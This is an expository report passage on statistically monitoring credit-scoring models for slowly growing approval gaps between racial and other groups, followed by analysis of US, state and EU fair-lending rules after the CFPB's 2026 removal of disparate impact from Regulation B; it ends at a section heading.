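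A lender should watch scores as well as approvals because a change in the model may barely affect approvals at the current cutoff. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2022) gives the example of an invented model that predicts salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day, a data error removes women's postgraduate degrees from their records, and their average predicted salary falls from $156 above men's to $8,677 below. The paper also compares the shares of women and men above three salary cutoffs. The four-fifths rule caught the error at only one cutoff, and a 20-point limit on the difference caught it at none. But these limits were loose. At the $100,000 cutoff, the difference moved by about nine points in a day, which chance would almost never produce with so many people, so a test for change would have caught the error there too.

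Some harms do not show up in scores or approvals. If wages rise in jobs that mostly Hispanic workers hold, Hispanic applicants may become more likely to repay while their applications look the same. The lender keeps approving them at the old rate, so the adverse impact ratio (AIR) stays flat while the lender rejects a growing number of Hispanic applicants who would have repaid.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) uses about 590,000 card transactions to simulate the wait for outcomes, which it calls a "blind period." The simulation altered the data in several ways and hid the fraud outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A monitor that watched signals such as scores and input variables detected every change that affected the inputs, but never one that affected only the relationship between the inputs and fraud. No monitor can detect that kind of change without outcomes,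 because nothing it observes has changed. While they wait for outcomes, some companies estimate a model's accuracy from its own predicted probabilities. Solozobov warns that when the relationship between inputs and fraud changes, these estimates usually make the model look better than it is.

### Adding up small deviations

The simplest monitors test each period separately. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes Amazon's product, which does this and alerts the operator when the gap between groups falls outside a range the operator has set. In a test on census income data with a gap of about 20 points, the alarms were almost always right with about 2,000 records. With about 200, they were right more than 80% of the time in the easier cases. Samples of that size are far too small to show a gap that grows by half a point a month.

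A CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries small deviations forward from one month to the next. The lender calculates

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \frac{g_t - g_0}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

where $g_t$ is the approval gap in month $t$, $g_0$ is the starting gap and $\sigma$ is the standard error of one month's gap. The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary noise from building up. The running total $S_t$ starts at zero, never falls below it, and raises an alarm when it passes a limit $h$.

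In the twelve-month example, the gap starts at 3 points and grows by half a point with each release. One month's gap has a standard error of about 1.24 points. The table uses an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 4, and shows what happens if every month's gap comes out exactly as expected.

| Month | Gap (points) | Rise since start (standard errors) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
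| 2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

The total passes 4 in month 6, when the AIR is 0.90. If the gap never grew, these settings would produce a false alarm about once every 336 months (28 years).

Testing each month separately would give the same false alarm rate as the CUSUM if the test flagged any rise of more than 2.75 standard errors, or 3.4 points. The expected gap passes that limit in month 7. Either alarm can come earlier or later by chance. The CUSUM has about a 54% chance of raising an alarm by month 5 and an 85% chance by month 6, compared with 39% and 62% for the single-month test.

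The CUSUM has a larger advantage over the single-month test when the change is small and permanent. If one update widened the gap by one point and nothing changed afterward, the CUSUM would take about 12 months on average to raise an alarm, while the single-month test would take more than three years.

These figures assume that the lender knows the starting gap. An estimate from a single month will often be off by a standard error, which is 1.24 points. An estimate that much too high delays the expected alarm to month 8. If the estimate is too low by the same amount, the total climbs by 0.5 a month even if nothing has changed, so a false alarm is likely within a year. Averaging the twelve months before the first update would reduce the standard error to about 0.36 points.

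A lender with a tenth of the applicants would have a standard error of about 3.9 points, and its expected total would not pass the limit until month 12. Any lender can speed up detection by scoring each month's applicants with both the current release and the reference release, then running the CUSUM on the difference between the two gaps. If each update changes 2% of decisions in each group, as in the earlier example for protected applicants, the large lender's expected total passes the limit in month 3. This CUSUM detects only changes in the model, so the lender still needs the ordinary CUSUM to detect changes in who applies.

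### Betting against the claim of fairness

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas an anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising one. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test, in which an imaginary skeptic bets that a model is unfair.

The skeptic starts with $1. Before each pair of decisions, one for a control applicant and one for a protected applicant, the skeptic chooses a bet $\lambda$. The stake $K$ then becomes

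$$K_t = K_{t-1}\left[1 + \lambda_t (Y_c - Y_p)\right]$$

where $Y_c$ and $Y_p$ are 1 if the control and protected applicants get approved and 0 if not. With a bet of 0.1, the stake grows by 10% when only the control applicant gets approved and shrinks by 10% when only the protected applicant does. If both groups have the same approval rate, these outcomes are equally likely and the skeptic makes no money on average. If the control group has a higher rate, the stake tends to grow.

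The skeptic may get lucky even in a fair game, but the chance that the stake *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. A lender that raises an alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life, even if it checks daily or after every pair. With an ordinary test at the 5% level, the overall risk of a false alarm grows each time the lender repeats the test on new data.

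The stake grows much faster when the gap in approval rates is larger. With the best possible bet, it typically reaches $20 after about 820 pairs if the rates are 60% and 54%, and after about 3,200 if they are 60% and 57%. The skeptic doesn't know the best bet in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts the bet based on the results of earlier ones.

Most lenders start with some gap, which a test for any gap would soon flag. Chugg and colleagues therefore also allow a tolerance, which they subtract from the difference in each round. The lender in the example could set a tolerance of 3 points and compare each protected applicant with the average of four control applicants. With a constant bet of 0.065 on a growing gap, the stake would typically fall to about $0.50 in the first two months and return to $1 in month 3. It would then reach about $4 in month 4 and $26 in month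 5, so the alarm would come about as early as the CUSUM's.

The model can change during the test because each bet concerns only the next decision, whichever release makes it. The test then checks whether the gap is zero, or within the tolerance, at every point in time. Chugg and colleagues prove that the test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open. The test may miss a gap that opens and then closes.

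A long quiet period can delay the alarm. If the gap stayed at 3 points for a year before it began to grow, the constant bet would lose money every month, and the stake would then need about ten months of growth, instead of five, to reach $20. An adjustable bet loses less because it shrinks when it isn't paying off. The CUSUM avoids the problem because its total can't fall below zero. A bettor can also start a new bet every month, but then loses the guaranteed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) uses a monitor with monthly restarts whose average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months in the worst case. In simulations of 12 years of monitoring with no change, it raised a false alarm in only 6 to 7% of runs.

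Chugg and colleagues compared betting with repeated ordinary tests on credit default, census and insurance data. Repeating a test on each new batch without correction was occasionally faster than betting, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. Correcting for repeated testing kept false alarms down while the model stayed the same, but made detection slower than betting. In one experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. All the methods then took longer to detect the unfairness, and even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded their intended false alarm rate, while betting did not. The researchers measured gaps in error rates using true outcomes already in all three datasets, but a lender would have to wait for those outcomes.

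A disparity close to the tolerance takes much longer to detect. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) tested income models for gaps of more than 5 points between women and men, with at most 4,000 decisions per audit. Detecting a 17-point gap took about 200 decisions on average. With gaps of about 9 points, the average was roughly 2,400, and more than a quarter of audits were inconclusive. When the audits compared error rates among people who truly had high incomes, gaps of about 8 points left 70 to 80% of audits inconclusive. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared the models' raw scores instead of their decisions, they could reject the models with 9-point gaps after about 700 cases. But a gap in average scores doesn't always mean a gap in approvals, and the method doesn't guarantee its error rates.

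### Several groups, small groups and estimated race

For a lender that tracks five groups, the Bonferroni correction raises the betting test's limit for each group from $20 to $100. In the twelve-month example, this delays the alarm by only about a month, because by then the stake is growing quickly.

Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026), in *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, studied how to combine the stakes instead. If five groups each have a stake of $3, no single group comes near $100, but the product of the five is $243. If one group has $30 and the other four have $0.50 each, the product is less than $2, so a product can hide a problem in one group. They recommend averaging the product with the ordinary average of the stakes, and prove that this works almost as well as whichever of the two works better in each case.

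Lenders should be careful with the product because it relies on the groups' data being independent. They may not be, since a Black woman of 65 belongs to three of the five groups, and the lender often compares several groups with the same white applicants. The ordinary average of the stakes remains valid when groups overlap.

Small groups are harder to monitor. If 60 members of a group apply each month, a change from a known starting gap must be about 18 points or more for a two-standard-error test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Ferrara calls the range below such a limit a "no-power zone". *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), which forms part of Ferrara's thesis, uses a standard test for large groups and a Bayesian one for small groups. The Bayesian test gives a valid range of uncertainty when the usual approximations fail, but it doesn't add data. To get more,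 the lender can only pool more months or score a larger file of past applicants.

Errors in estimated race also slow the monitor. With the BISG error rates used earlier, the measured gap grows by 0.35 points a month instead of 0.5, and the expected CUSUM alarm moves from month 6 to month 7. This assumes that the lender also used BISG to measure the starting gap. If an update changes the errors, the CUSUM adds up that change as if it were a real change in approvals.

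### Simulated drift in 21 models

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, published in September 2026, tested a CUSUM on 21 combinations of model and dataset, covering lending, criminal justice, income, health care and education. The study first reduced each model's gap between groups, using a method that can set different cutoffs for different groups. It then simulated a gradual drift that moved each gap 60% of the way back to its original size.

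The monitor accumulated any gap above 11 points and raised an alarm when the accumulated excess passed 10 points.

- It flagged nine models within two steps of launch, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 10 points.
- It flagged five models seven or eight steps into the simulated drift.
- It never flagged the other seven, including all four lending models.

The lending models' gaps were below 3 points even before the adjustment, so a partial return to those levels could not come near the limit. The main lending dataset also compared borrowers by income, not race. The absence of alarms therefore doesn't show that lending models are stable. It also doesn't show that the monitor missed anything, since the study set the size of each drift in advance.

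Some of the nine early alarms came from very small groups. The criminal justice test data had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the study measured the gap between the most and least favored groups regardless of group size. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people, one of the income models had a gap of 7.8 points and would not have triggered an alarm at launch. Another had a gap of 11.4 points, 0.4 above the level at which the monitor starts counting, so an alarm would have taken about 25 steps.

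This monitor would also miss the whole rise in the twelve-month example, because the gap grows from 3 points to 9 and never reaches 11. Measuring the rise from the starting gap solves that problem, but a lender that starts with a 15-point gap and stays there will never get an alarm, even if a fairer model is available. The lender therefore needs both a monitor for growth and a separate limit on the size of the gap. An initial search for less discriminatory alternatives also matters, because growth is measured from whatever gap remains after that search.

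### Clearing updates in advance

A monitor can find a growing disparity only after it has affected applicants. Ajarra and Basu's method, described earlier, would avoid this by checking updates before release. An update passes if its approval gap is within a margin $\epsilon$ of the audited model's gap.

They prove that an auditor can reliably find at least one qualifying model in the family of models the owner might switch to if and only if the family's *SP dimension* is finite. This dimension reflects how many different patterns of approval across groups the family can produce. For example, approving either of two women and rejecting everyone else produces the same gap, so the auditor doesn't need to tell these patterns apart. The SP dimension is therefore never larger than the usual measure of how hard it is to learn a model in the family. It can still be infinite for extremely flexible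 families, in which case no amount of data is enough.

The number of applications the auditor needs grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$, so halving the margin $\epsilon$ quadruples it. For a finite list of possible updates, it grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Going from a thousand possible updates to a million raises the number needed by about 60% if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of error. In tests with 1,000 applications, the estimated gap was off by about 2.3 points on criminal justice data and 0.8 on student data. The first error is larger than four months of drift in the example.

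The proofs also depend on conditions that few lenders meet. The audited applicants must be a random sample from a population that does not change, and the auditor must know each applicant's group and the full family of possible updates. The theory ignores the direction of the gap, so an update that turned a 3-point disadvantage for Black applicants into a 3-point disadvantage for white applicants would count as preserving fairness. If the lender audited each new release and used it as the benchmark for the next, twelve updates with allowed changes of up to $\epsilon$ each could add up to a change of $12\epsilon$.

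### Finding the cause of an alarm

The CUSUM gives a first clue about when the problem began, because a rise usually starts soon after the running total was last at zero, which was month 1 in the example. The lender can look for updates, new cutoffs or changes in advertising around that time, and should also rule out data errors. In Ghosh and colleagues' salary example, dividing the gap among the input variables traced most of it to education, where the error was.

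Next, the lender can separate the model's effect from the applicants'. Scoring current applicants with the reference release, as described earlier, is half of this check. The other half is to score the starting month's applicants with the current release. With the cutoff held constant, the approval gaps might look like this:

| Release | Starting month's applicants | Month 6 applicants |
|---|---|---|
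| Reference release | 3 points | 4 points |
| Current release | 4 points | 6 points |

The gap has grown by 3 points. The new applicants alone account for 1 point, and the updates alone account for another. The third appears only when the lender scores the new applicants with the new release. This could happen if the lender has started attracting more people with short credit histories while the updates have made the model score them less favorably. A lender that ran only the first check would attribute 2 points to the updates. After separating these effects, the lender should repeat the calculation with month 6's actual cutoff and overlays to see whether those added to the gap.

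Once repayment data arrive, the lender can also check whether the model still separates good risks from bad ones. A recession can raise defaults at every score without making the model worse at ranking borrowers. Xu separates the two with the formula

$$P(\text{outcome}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta\theta)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's prediction on a log-odds scale. A change in $\alpha$ makes the outcome more or less common at every score, while a change in $\beta$ means that the scores separate borrowers better or worse than before. Xu fixes the number of outcomes in each month and looks only at *which* loans they came from. Under this formula, that depends on $\beta$ and not on $\alpha$.

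Xu applied the method to early mortgage repayment, using 1.3 million Freddie Mac loans. In data from 2016 to 2025, the monitor for $\alpha$ raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one left unchanged since 2015. The monitor for $\beta$ detected a decline in the unchanged model in April 2018 and an improvement in the retrained one in August 2019. Part of the problem was therefore a change in how many people paid early, which a lender can correct without rebuilding the model.

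Xu did not study fairness, but a lender could run the same check on defaults within each racial group. If $\beta$ fell only among Black borrowers, the model would have become worse at telling good risks from bad ones in that group, and shifting all their predicted risks up or down wouldn't fix it. But Xu had 20,000 loans a month, and few lenders have that many for each group.

### Alarms that nobody acts on

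A large lender could easily have too many alarms to investigate. If it tracks three measures for five groups in each of 20 models, it needs 300 monitors. With the CUSUM settings above, it should expect about 11 false alarms a year. Flagging every monthly rise of more than two standard errors would produce about 80. Solozobov warns that alarms over harmless changes erode trust in monitoring. Raising the CUSUM limit from 4 to 5 cuts the expected number of false alarms to about four a year, and the expected alarm in the twelve-month example still comes in month 6.

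Black and colleagues found in interviews that fairness teams at many lenders can only advise, so even a correct alarm may have little effect. There seems to be no published evidence on how often or how quickly lenders act on such alarms.

A slow response to an alarm can do more harm than slow detection. In the example, each update causes 10 more protected applicants a month to lose approval. By the end of month 6, when the alarm sounds, 210 people have lost approval. If the lender then takes three months to respond while the updates continue, another 240 will. The lender can shorten this delay by deciding in advance who must respond to an alarm, and by pausing updates if nobody has explained the alarm within, say, 30 days. A pause would stop further updates from widening the gap, but the lender would still have to replace the current release, or return to an earlier one, to undo the harm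 already built into the model.

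## Do lenders still have to test for disparities?

No general federal rule has ever required US lenders to test their credit models for disparities on a schedule. Lenders tested because an unjustified disparity could make them liable. They can still be liable for this on home loans under the Fair Housing Act. For personal loans, car loans and credit cards, the CFPB has removed disparate impact from its rules under ECOA, which leaves state laws and the federal ban on intentional discrimination. That ban covers proxies, but it is hard to apply to a proxy that formed over twelve monthly updates without anyone choosing it.

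### What the CFPB removed

Since 1977, Regulation B had included a statement that Congress intended an "effects test", an older name for disparate impact, to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), in force since July 21, replaced it with a statement that ECOA does not provide for one. The agency also deleted two official comments, one explaining how the test worked and one warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged under it. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule, but the CFPB adopted it as proposed.

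The CFPB's argument rests on the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act has such wording in its ban on actions that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and federal employment law has similar wording. ECOA only forbids lenders to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other traits. In 2005, most of the justices agreed that a similarly worded clause in the age discrimination law does not cover disparate impact.

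The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied entirely on congressional committee reports. A 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB considers such reports too weak to outweigh ECOA's text. It also argues that disparate impact pushes lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which ECOA is supposed to prevent.

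Section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending, gives opponents a good answer to the textual argument. Like ECOA, it forbids lenders to "discriminate" and has no phrase about consequences, yet *Inclusive Communities* held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that section 805 includes an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination, while ECOA has no such exemption. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after it first enacted the section.

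The two sides also disagree about ECOA's rule on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider "the extent to which the creditor's failure of compliance was intentional". Opponents infer that a lender can violate ECOA unintentionally. The CFPB reads the phrase as covering different degrees of intent.

The text supports the CFPB's reading overall, but section 805 makes the case closer than the rule suggests. The CFPB also acknowledges that courts ultimately decide what ECOA means. By its count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds, and two more have assumed so without deciding. Borrowers can therefore still bring disparate impact claims and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading.

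### The lawsuits

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, the advocacy group Rise Economy, and two firms that help lenders test for discrimination, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, DC. They argue that the rule conflicts with ECOA and that the CFPB did not follow the required procedures. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they also challenge the appointment of the agency's acting director. If they won only on that point, the court could set the rule aside without ruling on disparate impact.

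The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, Judge Beryl Howell set January 12, 2027 as the due date for the last brief. The losing side will probably appeal, and the case may reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

The plaintiffs may first have to show that the rule directly interfered with their core activities, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance alleges that lenders will stop working with it on disparate impact under ECOA. If the alliance can document this, it will also have some of the first evidence that the rule is reducing testing.

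A second case began on October 29, 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Legal Defense Fund, which helped appoint Upstart's monitor, and the National Consumer Law Center represent them. The two courts could reach different conclusions about the same rule.

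A lender that stops testing in the meantime takes little risk under ECOA itself, because the statute protects anyone who follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. But the protection would not cover what the lender did after such a ruling. If a court restored the old rule in July 2027, a model updated monthly would by then include the effects of twelve releases since July 2026, and the lender would have to defend the disparity from the day of the ruling.

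### What federal law still covers

Disparate impact still applies to home loans because the Fair Housing Act is a separate statute and *Inclusive Communities* remains in force. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its rule on how to apply the disparate impact test and leaving the matter to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) proposed similar deletions in its rules for organizations that receive its funding. Neither change appears to be final. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* concludes that deleting the rule would not end the protection but could make it harder to enforce.

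The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but unlike ECOA, it doesn't cover age, marital status or income from public assistance. If a mortgage model's updates gradually lowered approval rates for applicants over 62, the lender would no longer face a federal disparate impact claim under the CFPB's reading, although it would still face one if the decline affected Black applicants.

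A slow build-up also makes a Fair Housing Act claim harder to bring, because *Inclusive Communities* requires the plaintiff to identify a policy that caused the disparity. In the earlier twelve-month example, a plaintiff who challenged only the latest update could point only to a fall of half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. The plaintiff would do better to challenge the current release as a whole, or the lender's practice of checking each update only against the last one. The plaintiff could also propose the reference release as the less discriminatory alternative, if it still predicts defaults about as well as the current one.

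### A proxy that nobody chose

The new version of Regulation B still forbids some proxies. A neutral criterion violates ECOA if it works as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected trait. The CFPB's definition is narrower than the one Relman Colfax used for Upstart because it depends on why the lender uses a variable, not only on why the variable predicts default.

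Suppose the protected group's approval rate in the twelve-month example falls because the updates have gradually created a proxy for race. The lender's CUSUM raises an alarm in month 6, after 210 protected applicants have lost approval. The lender records the alarm and carries on, and another 570 lose approval by the end of month 12. Nobody designed the proxy or knew about it before the alarm, so it would be very hard to show intent for the first six months. It is difficult to say whether the lender's decision to continue makes the later harm intentional.

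The Supreme Court's best-known statement on discriminatory intent comes from *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans an absolute preference for many government jobs, knowing that almost all veterans were men. The Court upheld the preference because the state had acted "in spite of" the harm to women and not "because of" it. A lender could likewise argue that it kept its model because the model forecasts default well, despite regretting the disparity. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts have often used the same test under civil rights statutes, and the CFPB's wording about "the intention of" disadvantaging people closely resembles it.

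The CFPB's explanation of its rule also supports the lender. Many commenters argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decisions. The agency answered that proxies and pretexts remain unlawful, but that if neutral policies with unequal effects otherwise escape liability under ECOA, Congress made that choice.

A model's innocent origin doesn't settle whether the lender intended to discriminate. The CFPB's comment applies to criteria "designed *or applied*" with the forbidden intention, and a lender applies its model every time it scores someone. *Feeney* likewise covers a decision-maker who selected or *reaffirmed* a policy because of its effects. In *Columbus Board of Education v. Penick*, also from 1979, the Court accepted that foreseeable effects are relevant evidence of a forbidden purpose, though they don't prove it alone.

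The CFPB's own reading of the rule on punitive damages also gives plaintiffs some help. To explain how that rule could make sense without disparate impact, the agency argued that even reckless disregard for the law is intentional behavior, and cited a dictionary that defines disregard as conscious indifference to consequences. A lender that saw the alarm and ignored it looks consciously indifferent. But the passage concerns the size of damages after a court has found a violation. It also refers to disregard for the *law*, and if ECOA does not prohibit unequal effects, a lender that ignores them is not disregarding the law.

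The outcome may therefore depend on what the lender knew. An alarm about approval rates is probably not enough, since it shows only that a gap is growing, and the lender could reasonably think that the applicants had changed or that the model had become better at measuring risk. Suppose instead that the lender traces the gap to the earlier combination of phone plans and credit union accounts, and finds that the combination predicts default among applicants as a whole but not within any racial group. The lender now knows that the combination is useful only because it reveals race, and can hardly claim another reason for continuing to use it. If the combination also predicts default within each group, the lender has a much better defense.

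The CFPB's current reading of ECOA gives lenders a reason not to measure disparities, because a lender that monitors carefully may create evidence of intent that it would otherwise be unlikely to have on record. Congress added a privilege for lenders' self-tests to ECOA in 1996, but Regulation B limits it to tests that produce information not available from loan files, such as sending people to pose as applicants. The privilege would usually not cover ordinary monitoring of approvals. Some industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The agency declined to add anything to the rule, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

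A lender that finds a proxy should also be careful how it explains removing it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic firefighters would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was intentional discrimination unless the city had strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. If ECOA no longer recognizes disparate impact, a personal loan company may have lost that justification under federal law. *Ricci* was about employment and about results that people had already earned, so it may not apply to choosing a model for future applicants. Still, the lender is safer if it removes the proxy for having no legitimate predictive value, because that reason is valid whatever the effect on approval rates.

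The CFPB's new comment has been in force for less than five months, and no decision seems to have applied it to a model that changed through updates. Courts have not settled whether leaving a model in use counts as applying a proxy with intent, or whose intent matters when a vendor updates the model and the lender makes the decisions. Two industry commenters wanted the CFPB to declare that statistical imbalances alone don't establish intentional discrimination, but it refused to say how much statistics can prove and left that to the courts.

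### What the states require

State law can still make a lender liable for unintended disparities, even on loans that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact liability remains lawful and enforceable, that civil rights laws cover loan applications, and that federal agencies cannot change state law. They recommend collecting data as one way to keep policies fair, but the guidance creates no obligations beyond existing law, so it doesn't add a duty to test. How far the guidance applies to personal loans depends on each state's statutes.

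In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting model for disparate impact, and that it had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college in a way that penalized Black and Hispanic applicants. The federal government recalculates these default rates every year, so a model that uses them can produce different approval gaps even when nobody updates it.

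The settlement requires Earnest to maintain a model governance system that includes fair lending tests. It binds only Earnest, and no court ruled on the allegations. Still, it shows that a state may treat failure to test as an offense in itself, which the CFPB's rule does not. But a lender could meet a duty to test and still miss a slow decline if it compared each release only with the one before it.

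New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate impact rule on December 15, 2025, which covers home lending, housing and employment, among other areas. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's account of what it requires:

- A person who challenges a lender's policy can rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants.
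- The person does not have to show that the gap is large or statistically significant.
- In housing and home lending, the business has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative could have achieved the same goal.

This account comes from an opponent of the rule, and no judge had ruled on the suit when Romero wrote. If the account is accurate, a lender in New Jersey could not defend itself by showing that the gap might be due to chance. This matters a great deal for small updates, because chance could often explain a gap after a single update or at a small lender.

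The third point would make old releases more important, because a lender would have to show that none of them served the same purpose with less harm. It could do this only if it had kept them and compared them with the current release. The first point could make the lender's monitoring less useful as a defense, because the lender could not rebut a claim based on census figures by showing that its AIR stayed flat among its own applicants.

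The association argues that lenders can safely avoid liability under the rule only by making decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. It asks the court to strike down the rule under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, or to hold that federal law overrides the rule. It also complains that every member lending in New Jersey must now pay to check whether its underwriting and pricing affect groups unequally. The rule therefore seems to be making lenders test in practice, although the association describes a risk of liability rather than a testing schedule.

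### Would small updates ever trigger a new assessment?

Under disparate impact laws, lenders are responsible for the results of their credit models but can choose when to test them. Colorado and the European Union, however, have rules that specify when an AI system must be reassessed.

| Rule | What prompts an assessment | Would twelve small updates prompt one? |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | First use | No |
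| | Each year of use | Yes, once a year |
| | An intentional and substantial modification | Probably not |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement | Nothing, because it drops the assessment | No |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification | Probably not, if the provider planned them |
| | Post-market monitoring, which is ongoing | Yes, if it tracks disparities |

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required a company that used a high-risk system, such as a credit model, to reassess it within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. The act defined this as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A monthly update that lowers one group's approval rate by half a percentage point would probably not qualify, because the drop is too small to distinguish from chance. After several declines in a row, another would be foreseeable, but the company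 could then argue that the risk was no longer new. The act also excluded changes that a system made through continued learning, if the company had planned for them and documented them in its first assessment.

Colorado's replacement act removed the yearly assessment, which had the best chance of catching a slow build-up because it did not depend on the size of any change. But in the twelve-month example, 780 protected applicants would have lost approval before the first annual review, compared with 210 before the CUSUM's alarm. The review would also have needed to compare the model with the previous year's release to show the decline.

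The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its requirements for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, has to check that the system meets the requirements before putting it on the market, and again after a substantial modification. Under the act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.

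A vendor that retrains every month can describe the retraining in its first assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The exception makes sense for a vendor that has specified how much the model may change. The exception would be far too generous if a vendor only had to write that it will retrain the model monthly on new data, since almost any disparity could then develop within the plan.

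If the vendor did not plan the updates, the result depends on whether each one counts as a separate change, which the definition does not make clear. If each does, perhaps none of the twelve affects compliance. But the definition refers to the *initial* assessment, so a regulator could argue that the current system should be compared with the one the provider first assessed. All twelve updates would then count together, much as they do under China's rules for medical software.

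Post-market monitoring offers better protection because it doesn't depend on a triggering event. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that the system still complies with the act. A provider that tracked approval rates by group could detect the decline even if no single update counted as substantial. But the article does not prescribe a disparity measure or a limit, and a vendor may not know which applicants its clients approved.

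Article 15 of the act also addresses one cause of the build-up. It requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the data the systems later learn from. When a lender retrains a model only on borrowers it approved, the model's earlier outputs affect which borrowers it later learns from. The duty covers how developers design the system, so it applies even if no update is large enough to trigger a new assessment.

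## How do periodic examinations compare with continuous monitoring?

Periodic examinations can find a growing disparity years later than continuous monitoring would, and most federal examiners have stopped looking for disparate impact. But examiners, unlike a monitor that the lender runs itself, can demand the lender's records and order it to fix problems.

### How an examination works

A fair lending examination is a regulator's periodic review of a lender, covering records from a limited period. Federal examiners still rely on the OCC, FDIC, Federal Reserve Board, OTS and NCUA's *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual from 2009. (The NCUA supervises credit unions, and the OTS no longer exists.)

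Examiners begin by choosing what to review. Each option, or "focal point" in the manual's terms, combines a loan product, a market, a decision center, a time period and two groups to compare. For example, one might compare a bank's Atlanta office's decisions on car loans for Hispanic and white applicants last year. Examiners rank the options mainly by risk and review as many as their resources allow. They also interview managers and read internal records to judge how well the lender polices itself. If its compliance program is strong, they sample fewer files.

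For the file comparison, examiners draw one sample of denied applicants from the protected group and one of approved applicants from the control group, normally from the 12 months before the examination. They set aside the clear cases and compare the marginal ones. If a bank approved a white applicant with heavy debts and denied a Hispanic applicant with similar debts and income, examiners ask the bank to explain the difference. If the explanation isn't credible, they may conclude that the bank discriminated.

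This method works best when loan officers use their own judgment. It rarely detects discrimination in an automated model's decisions, because any single release of the model gives identical applications the same score. Examiners can still find discrimination in the exceptions staff make to those decisions, and the manual directs them to include these exceptions in the sample. When a lender uses credit scoring, an agency's policy may call for a statistical analysis instead, but, as noted earlier, controlling for the lender's own score can hide discrimination.

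Model updates make it harder to compare applicants' files. A bank might approve a white applicant in February and deny a Hispanic applicant with the same qualifications in October, then truthfully explain that the model changed in between. Examiners who accept this explanation could overlook a disparity that the updates created. They can't detect it from one pair of files, so they would have to check whether the updates reduced approvals more for Hispanic applicants than for white applicants.

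### What the CFPB asks about models

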